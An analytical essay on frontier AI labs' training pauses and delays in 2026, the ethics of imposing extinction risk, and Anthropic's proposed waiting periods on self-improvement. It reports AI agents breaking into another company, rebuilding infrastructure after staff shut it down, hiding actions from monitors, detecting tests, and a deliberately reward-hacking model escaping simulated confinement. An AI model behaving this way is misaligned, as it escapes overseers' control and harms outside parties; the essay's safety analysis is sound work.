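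The pauses did not persuade the US government to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes".

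### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It did estimate that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. The only outside figure is for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reported. That leaves out staff time and the value of the delayed training.

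The pause delayed OpenAI's largest run by at most about five weeks, since OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July and restarted the run on 28 August. If OpenAI's models were improving at the rate Anthropic has reported, with the length of task they can complete doubling every four months, five weeks of progress would let them complete tasks about 22% longer. The real loss was probably smaller, because much of OpenAI's other research continued.

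Other evidence suggests that the pause set OpenAI back only modestly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold, than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The figure comes from OpenAI and counts small experiments the same as large ones, so it may partly reflect researchers turning to smaller projects. But it shows that researchers still had plenty to do during the pause. On 8 September the company revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

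The loss to investors may have been larger. Altman said in mid-September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, as Martin noted. The training pauses may have had little to do with the delay, since Nolan had reported a few days earlier that the offering was already slipping towards 2027.

A pause can also save a company money. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that the company would have lost more researchers without a pause. Replacing them is slow and expensive, so a lab that counts only the idle training time will overestimate the net cost of a short pause.

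### Repair and precaution

In most of these pauses, a lab stopped the work involved after something had gone wrong, and resumed it once its engineers thought they had fixed the fault. A precautionary pause begins earlier, when a lab has found no fault but cannot show that its next model will be safe.

The argument for unilateral slowdowns requires labs to pause as a precaution, before a system fails. A company whose software breaks into other businesses has ordinary reasons to stop, including lawsuits and its own security, and would do so even if it weren't worried about loss of control. A pause for repairs also ends after a few weeks, so it hardly tests whether a lab will give up its competitive position. Most importantly, repair works only if people can still correct the system after it fails, which they couldn't do if they had lost control of it.

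OpenAI's repairs do not inspire much confidence, partly because a capable model may find another route after one is closed. The fix in early July lasted two days. After the much larger effort in August, a research model got onto the internet again in September. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system that they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

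A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

The hold on Astra came closest to precaution, because Astra had no part in the break-in and OpenAI slowed its development over what the model might be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The if-then rule in OpenAI's framework served roughly the purpose intended for the pledge that Anthropic withdrew in February. OpenAI held back work on its best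 model because of a warning in its own tests, even though it was racing its rivals and preparing to sell shares.

But the rule was not very demanding. OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra less than four weeks after raising the alarm. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the same finding may have different consequences for the next model. Freedman told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and how hard it is for a lab to verify alignment internally. The rule would face a much harder test if it required a hold of several months while a rival was about to release something better.

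Anthropic had taken some precautions in the spring, before the summer's incidents. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains Claude, for about a month. It was building them faster than it could check them for flaws, such as ways to get a reward by cheating. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and put them back only after fixing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

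A later experiment suggests this work was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, then put it through simulations based partly on the incidents at both companies. The model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack simulated outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Still, the July incidents happened in tests run by outside partners, a source of danger that Anthropic hadn't thought of and that the spring effort largely overlooked.

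The break-in also bears on whether a lab reduces the total risk by stopping. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test of a model that customers would never use. The attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not been training and testing such models, whatever its rivals were doing. This is some evidence for Gan's assumption that every lab adds its own risk, and against Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster.

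In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave the personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Nobody can know in advance whether there will be another, but a lab that stops only after something goes wrong is relying on getting another warning and still being able to act on it.

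## A resignation, and whether a low probability of disaster makes training acceptable

On 8 September 2026, eleven days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years researching pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task.

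Reports differ on the day of the post. Nolan dated it to a Monday, while the Associated Press story that MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) said Tuesday. Fortune (2026) later gave the date as 8 September, a Tuesday. That date is correct, because X derives a post's ID from the time of posting, and the ID of Coxon's post corresponds to just after 5 p.m. in California that day.

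Coxon thought the two companies were failing in different ways. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would be as responsible, so Anthropic had the best chance of building superintelligence safely. This is the standard reply to unilateral restraint. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, not fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

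Coxon's testimony is better evidence of what people inside the labs believe than of wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he hardly fits the common criticism that such warnings are a way to inflate a company's value. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

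Two senior colleagues supported him the same evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, although researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

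Another Fortune article (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023. It was much rarer for people still in charge of a lab's safety work to agree publicly and give a number. They shared Coxon's view of the danger but, unlike him, decided to stay in their jobs.

A 10% chance of extinction is not low by any ordinary standard. Suppose instead that a developer about to train a system that people could not control puts the chance at 1%. It has to decide whether this low estimate makes training acceptable.

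### Why a low estimate may not be enough

Suppose someone loads one bullet into a hundred-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. This is wrong even if the chamber is empty, because the stranger never agreed to the risk. A developer that trains an uncontrollable system imposes a similar risk on everyone alive. People who live near a nuclear plant can move away or vote for politicians who promise to close it, but nobody can move away from superintelligence, and most people cannot vote in the country where the leading labs operate. Coxon's complaint that companies should not make this decision alone is a version of the same objection, which approval by one country's legislature would only partly answer.

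The estimate may also be too unreliable to justify training. Nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The essay also describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Coxon said that models can now detect when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

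Surveys do not solve this problem. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified loss of control as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Even if different people answered the two questions, the result suggests that wording alone can double an estimate.

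When a risk estimate is very low, even a small doubt about it can raise the overall risk substantially. Suppose a developer's analysis gives a risk of 1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 20%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the original estimate. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this kind of argument in 2010 about the safety of particle accelerators. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy went further in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a 2023 article in Nautilus, arguing that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high and that companies must prove their products safe. No technology could meet that standard if proof meant certainty. A more reasonable requirement is that the risk be tolerable even on a pessimistic estimate, not only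 on the developer's best guess.

Another objection is that the disaster would be irreversible. Engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes and changing their designs, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone or left people unable to intervene. A developer that waits can still build the system later, with better knowledge, but it cannot undo building a system that proves uncontrollable. The risk also accumulates across generations of models. If each carries a 1% chance of extinction, ten together carry a 9.6% chance.

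These objections concern bad outcomes, but losing control could be a harm even if the system behaved well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kind master is still unfree, because the slave depends on a kindness that the master could withdraw. People living under a benevolent system that they could not correct would be in a similar position. If that counts as a harm, its probability is close to 100% rather than 1%, because the developer knows in advance that people will not be able to control the system. A low probability of disaster would then not be a defence of training it.

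This last objection is more open to dispute than the others. Some people might prefer being governed well to governing themselves, and everyone already depends on markets and institutions that no individual controls. But those institutions consist of people, and other people can reform them. A generation that gave up control to AI would also make that choice for its descendants.

### The risks of ordinary life

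A ban on ever risking other people's lives would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives to a shop slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, and anyone who goes to work with a cold may infect a frail person. People therefore can't need everyone's consent for every risk they impose, but that doesn't make every small risk permissible. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who believed in strong individual rights, conceded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that it is hard to find a principled way to decide which probabilities are too high.

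Another philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson, proposed a middle position in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and live under laws that require drivers to have licences and insurance.

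Frontier AI does much worse on the same test. A farmer in Kenya imposes no comparable risk on Anthropic's staff and has no part in writing the rules they work under. The farmer may benefit greatly from AI, but only if companies and governments pass the benefits on. No insurer could compensate anyone after human extinction. A lab could come closer to passing if it accepted public rules and committed to sharing the gains. On Hansson's view, whether a risk is acceptable depends on institutions as well as its probability.

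The odds still matter, and 1% is a very high probability for a disaster this large. Multiplying the 8 billion people alive by a 1% chance that everyone dies gives 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide from all causes in fifteen months. Hubinger's 10% gives 800 million.

Regulators set much lower limits in other dangerous industries. American and European aviation rules allow each type of system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If an aircraft has a hundred such types of failure, a passenger would have to fly nonstop for about eleven years to face a 1% chance of dying from one of them.

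The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for nuclear power is one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. A 1% risk from AI spread over a decade is about one in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times that rate, and almost all of humanity would survive a reactor accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive offers a closer comparison because its limit applies to each person. It holds that an industry should expose a member of the public to no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year. A 1% AI risk over a decade is ten times that limit, for everyone on Earth at once.

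These limits come from industries with long accident records, and a society might reasonably accept more danger from a technology that could cure most diseases. But the people who face unusually high risks for the sake of progress, such as test pilots and patients in early drug trials, are mostly volunteers.

### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, has made the most detailed case that delay also kills people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

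Bostrom began with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumed, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

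(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure says little about what a lab should do, because a lab can also wait while safety improves. Bostrom's next model covers that choice. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. In the simplest version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

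(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. Bostrom set m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose the risk starts at Hubinger's 10%. If safety work halves it every year, the formula recommends waiting about 19 months, until it is 3.4%. If safety work removes only a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the recommended wait is about five weeks.

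These waits are too short because Bostrom's model uses too high a death rate for the early years. At 2.5%, 200 million people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Bostrom chose 2.5% to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away, and a short delay affects only the people who die during it. With a death rate of 0.8%, the recommended wait is about three years if the risk halves each year and about five if it falls by a fifth each year. The argument that people will die during a delay is sound, but on these numbers it supports waiting several years.

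The same reasoning gives a rough test for shorter delays. If superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, which is a generous assumption, about 5 million people would die because of a month's delay. A 0.06 percentage point increase in the chance that everyone dies would result in the same number of expected deaths. A month of safety work therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers that chance by more than 0.06 percentage points.

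Bostrom's more elaborate models account for people's impatience, their aversion to gambling with their lives, and the better quality of life after superintelligence. These factors change the length of the best delay, but it usually stays modest. But the models include only people alive today. Bostrom showed in an earlier paper that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction.

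The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, and the operation does not endanger everyone else in the hospital. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict here, since old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait. A lab that launches early is therefore choosing between these groups. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

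Bostrom did not derive any policy from the models alone, partly because a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. It could also shift development to less scrupulous groups or end in a sudden jump in capabilities, as Larsen and colleagues feared a cap on loss might. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until AGI can be built, then pausing before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system and each month of work should improve safety the most.

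The paper is more favourable to unilateral restraint than its surgery analogy suggests. Bostrom compares different kinds of pause and finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. Its main limitation is that the leader is only a few months ahead.

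### Amodei's "cosmic dice"

In his November essay, Amodei objected to posing the question as if building AI were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The same systems can also help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks people can make the risks very small, though never zero, with the right choices.

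Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed, and a lab with better methods could lower Hubinger's figure. But a developer has to decide whether to start a particular training run using the methods it has at the time. Some risk remains at that point, and the people exposed to it still have not agreed to it.

If choices can greatly reduce the risk, the case for waiting becomes stronger. A surgeon who could halve a patient's risk by practising for another month would need a good reason to operate today. Amodei accepts this to some extent, since he now wants to slow development. His argument gives less support to the claim that building superintelligence is acceptable while nobody knows which choices would make it safe. Hubinger, who leads the work on that question at Amodei's company, says there is no plan yet.

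Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to think that nobody can build AI safely. Hunt and Yampolskiy reverse the burden of proof and want companies to show that their systems are safe. Under Amodei's condition, Anthropic could train a dangerous model as long as it believed that someone could build a safe one. A more protective condition would require Anthropic to stop unless it has good evidence that its next model will be safe.

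### If a rival would build it worse

The people Coxon described at Anthropic would give the standard reply that a less careful rival would build superintelligence instead. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence and a 10% chance if its rival does. The table shows four cases, assuming the two labs' risks are independent.

| What happens | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
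|---|---|---|
| The lab builds, and the rival does not | 5% | 400 million |
| The lab stops, and the rival builds | 10% | 800 million |
| Both build | 14.5% | 1.16 billion |
| The lab stops, and the rival has a 40% chance of building | 4% | 320 million |

If the choice is between the first two cases, building avoids 400 million expected deaths. But this assumes that the rival will certainly build if the lab stops and certainly won't if the lab continues. If the rival is less than 50% likely to build after the lab stops, stopping is safer. Even if the rival is certain to build after the lab stops, continuing reduces the risk only if it has at least a 47% chance of preventing the rival from building its own system. How a lab would do that is unclear. Releasing a product first does not stop a competitor from finishing its own, as Google showed after ChatGPT appeared.

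A lab could also reduce the total risk by making its rival more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practice drew them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the example, if both labs build, the first lab would have to cut its rival's risk from 10% to about 5.3% to keep the total no higher than if it had stopped. A story about recruitment is weak evidence for such a large effect. Amodei also acknowledges that a lab at the front speeds up the whole field.

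A lab that wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore often stop, even by its own estimates. It should build only if it is fairly confident that its rival will go ahead otherwise, and that its own work will either prevent this or make the rival about twice as safe. In that case, expected value favours building because the lab's 5% risk is smaller than the rival's 10%. A rule against building would still forbid it, because the lab would be imposing the 5% risk itself, while the rival would be responsible for the 10%.

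Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended a version of this rule, arguing that it is "deontologically evil" to build something that might kill everyone. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they would have better results than the alternatives. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but thinks that anyone building such a thing needs a very good reason not to stop. This version allows exceptions, so a lab could accept it and still argue that its rival gives it a good enough reason to continue.

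The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and make faster progress. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning was too quick, because it made no distinction between George making the weapons himself and somebody else making them. A researcher at a frontier lab could refuse to build superintelligence for the same reason, while knowing somebody else will probably build it.

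If the estimates are right, following the rule in the conflicting case results in 400 million more expected deaths, which is a lot to accept to avoid being the one responsible. Many people who believe in moral rules would make an exception for stakes that high.

A better defence of the rule is that labs are poor judges of whether they qualify for the exception. Each lab has a commercial reason to believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If three labs each put their own risk at 5% and the others' at 10%, each will conclude that it should build, and at least two of them will be wrong. If a lab's own risk is actually 10%, building in a rival's place does not make disaster less likely. Even someone who cares only about results could therefore prefer a rule against building to an exception that every lab would grant itself. A lab that relies on the exception should at least publish its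 risk estimates for itself and its rivals and let outsiders check them.

### What OpenAI's pledge rules out

OpenAI has publicly adopted something close to such a rule. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future. They called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make, as Constantin reported. Read literally, the pledge does not depend on any estimate of how likely disaster is, and OpenAI could not break it to cure disease or because a rival was about to build something worse.

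Altman and Brockman also seem to accept that losing control can be harmful even if AI behaves well. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they warned that even if a superintelligence were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An aligned system that always stopped when told to would still be under control in one sense, but people who could not understand what it was doing would not know when to tell it to stop.

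The pledge does not specify what chance of losing control OpenAI will accept. Altman said in an interview on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). No lab says it wants to hand over control, so a promise not to do so deliberately requires almost no change from OpenAI. If the promise also covers accidents, OpenAI has to say how likely an accident must be before it stops training. That threshold cannot be zero, because the company is still training more capable models and its chief scientist says that training runs can surprise it.

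"Control" is just as unclear. No lab appears to have defined an uncontrollable system precisely enough to be bound by the definition. OpenAI says its first limit should depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, but it has not said how much they must be able to see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face rebuilt their message board after staff had shut it down, which suggests that OpenAI had lost control of them. But staff eventually stopped them, so by a looser standard OpenAI never lost control. Without a precise definition, OpenAI could continue after a similar incident and say that it had kept its promise.

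Labs can write more precise rules. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability, which led to the hold on Astra, describes what a model would have to do to reach it. A comparable rule for control could require staff to stop every copy of a model within a fixed time while the model tries to prevent it, and monitors to catch a fixed share of planted attempts to evade them.

A lab can run such a test only on a model that already exists, but the pledge is about whether to train the next one. The lab therefore has to leave a safety margin, which should grow if its ability to monitor models is declining, as Pachocki says OpenAI's is. If results are getting worse fast enough that a successor might fail, the rule would have to forbid the next large training run even though the current model still passes.

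## Anthropic's delays and waiting periods in autumn 2026

Anthropic had planned to start a large training run, the pretraining of its next model, in November 2026. Nothing had gone wrong, but it moved the start to January to improve its security and alignment first. Most of the summer's pauses were made to fix problems, so this delay is a better test of what a leading lab will give up as a precaution. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second of two essays on pacing, along with a short waiting period before new models can help build their successors.

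### Why Amodei changed his mind

In the first essay, published in September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier lab to act as though the incident had happened to it.

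Amodei still considered the 2023 call for a pause premature, because models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or hacking. Current models can do these things, and he wants an extra year or two to learn from them how to align stronger ones. The delay would also give the public more time to debate how society should use AI.

He proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators to check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Some bank supervisors already work alongside bank staff in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek similar coordination with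 authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping export controls.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. It could not make the other agreements alone, but it could have limited its own rate of progress without an agreement. It began to do so on a small scale in November.

### A speed limit for AI that improves AI

In the second essay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts. Labs would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the law would also require embedded evaluators. It would limit the speed of self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

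The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

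In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period on behalf of the AI Futures Project but wants a longer one. The group would also rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. Amodei has more confidence in blocking models that reach a capability threshold before safety has caught up. Lifland expects constant disputes over which models to block, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably.

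### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this line.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), when METR assessed Anthropic, it calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

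An outsider with access can correct a misleading impression, but Anthropic could still remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers could not see that evidence for themselves. Lorica noted that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. Embedded evaluators may therefore need more access to check the company's other promises.

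Anthropic is delaying pretraining by "at least six weeks, from November to January" because it decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. The delay covers only pretraining, so Anthropic can continue its research and the later training of models it has already pretrained. Amodei did not give a measurable standard in the announcement that the new safeguards must meet before the run begins, so Anthropic will judge when they are good enough.

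Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Moving researchers away from capability work could slow the company for longer than six weeks.

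The waiting period lasts 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time the company will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. He said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

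This promise has large exceptions. Staff can use the new model for safety research immediately, and can continue capability research with the previous one. A model that is only cheaper to run would not trigger the wait. Taken literally, the promise also does not cover researchers' use of an unfinished version during training. Somebody also has to decide what counts as capability research, since the same code may serve both a safety experiment and a training run.

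Outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic keeps the promise. An embedded evaluator could check by comparing the date training ended with records of what staff then asked the model to do. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. But 14 days leaves little time for outsiders to study the model itself. METR needed eleven weeks to assess research acceleration, which would fit within a 90-day wait.

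### How much the delays slow progress

METR measured Anthropic's pace between 12 August and 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. Its overall estimate, that the pace had doubled, was uncertain, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

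Including other labs' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also studied mainly tasks with clear answers, so its estimate may not apply to messier work.

At double speed, six weeks of work produce as much progress as twelve weeks did before October 2025, or about 8 to 18 weeks using METR's range. Even if Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks and ran at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make 77% more progress than in a year at its old pace. By Anthropic's own June figure, the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would postpone a 27% increase in task length, and a complete 14-day stop an 8% increase.

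The actual delay stops much less than that. Lifland estimated that postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The delay may still be worthwhile, because its main purpose is to protect and align the next model better. Whether it achieves that depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

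Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic loses only a few days of research progress and gives up much less of its lead than Amodei suggested. Its commercial loss could be larger if customers have to wait longer for the next model.

A fixed waiting period slows progress more when labs produce new models quickly. Suppose a lab takes 60 days to develop each model, using the previous one to help. If all research stopped for 14 days after each model, the cycle would grow to 74 days and progress would be 19% slower. With a 180-day cycle, the same pause would make progress only 7% slower.

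Research continues with the older model during the wait. If each new model made research 20% faster than the last, 14 days of work with the older model would equal 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would delay research by only 2.3 days. The table shows how much slower progress becomes in each case.

| Wait and cycle | If research stops during the wait | If research continues with the older model |
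|---|---|---|
| 14 days, two-month cycle | 19% | 4% |
| 14 days, six-month cycle | 7% | 1% |
| 60 days, two-month cycle | 50% | 14% |
| 60 days, six-month cycle | 25% | 5% |

The 20% figure is only an illustration. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set the lab back seven days. A waiting period therefore slows a lab little when successive models are close in ability, and most when models arrive quickly and each is much better at research than the last, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown.

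The estimated effects are also modest in more detailed models. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60-to-90-day wait, the estimated delays were about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

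These delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Even the 60-day version adds about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) reached a larger figure for Anthropic's wait, 84 days (six times 14), by assuming that six more generations of Claude would lead to a point of no return and that no progress happened during the waits. He still considered this hopelessly inadequate.

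There may be little time left to extend the waiting period. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably become able to replace all of a lab's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

Anthropic's delay went beyond what its own policy required. After dropping its pledge to halt, the company promised to delay only when it had a clear lead or when its rivals could show that they had contained the risk. Amodei described a close race and delayed anyway. Anthropic probably lost little by doing so, but the decision is some evidence that it will restrain itself when rivals are close.

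### The race to the top

Amodei rejects a full stop because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He also thinks Anthropic makes the industry safer through a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. Its risk reports also help the public oversee AI.

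Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who believed something very close to that.

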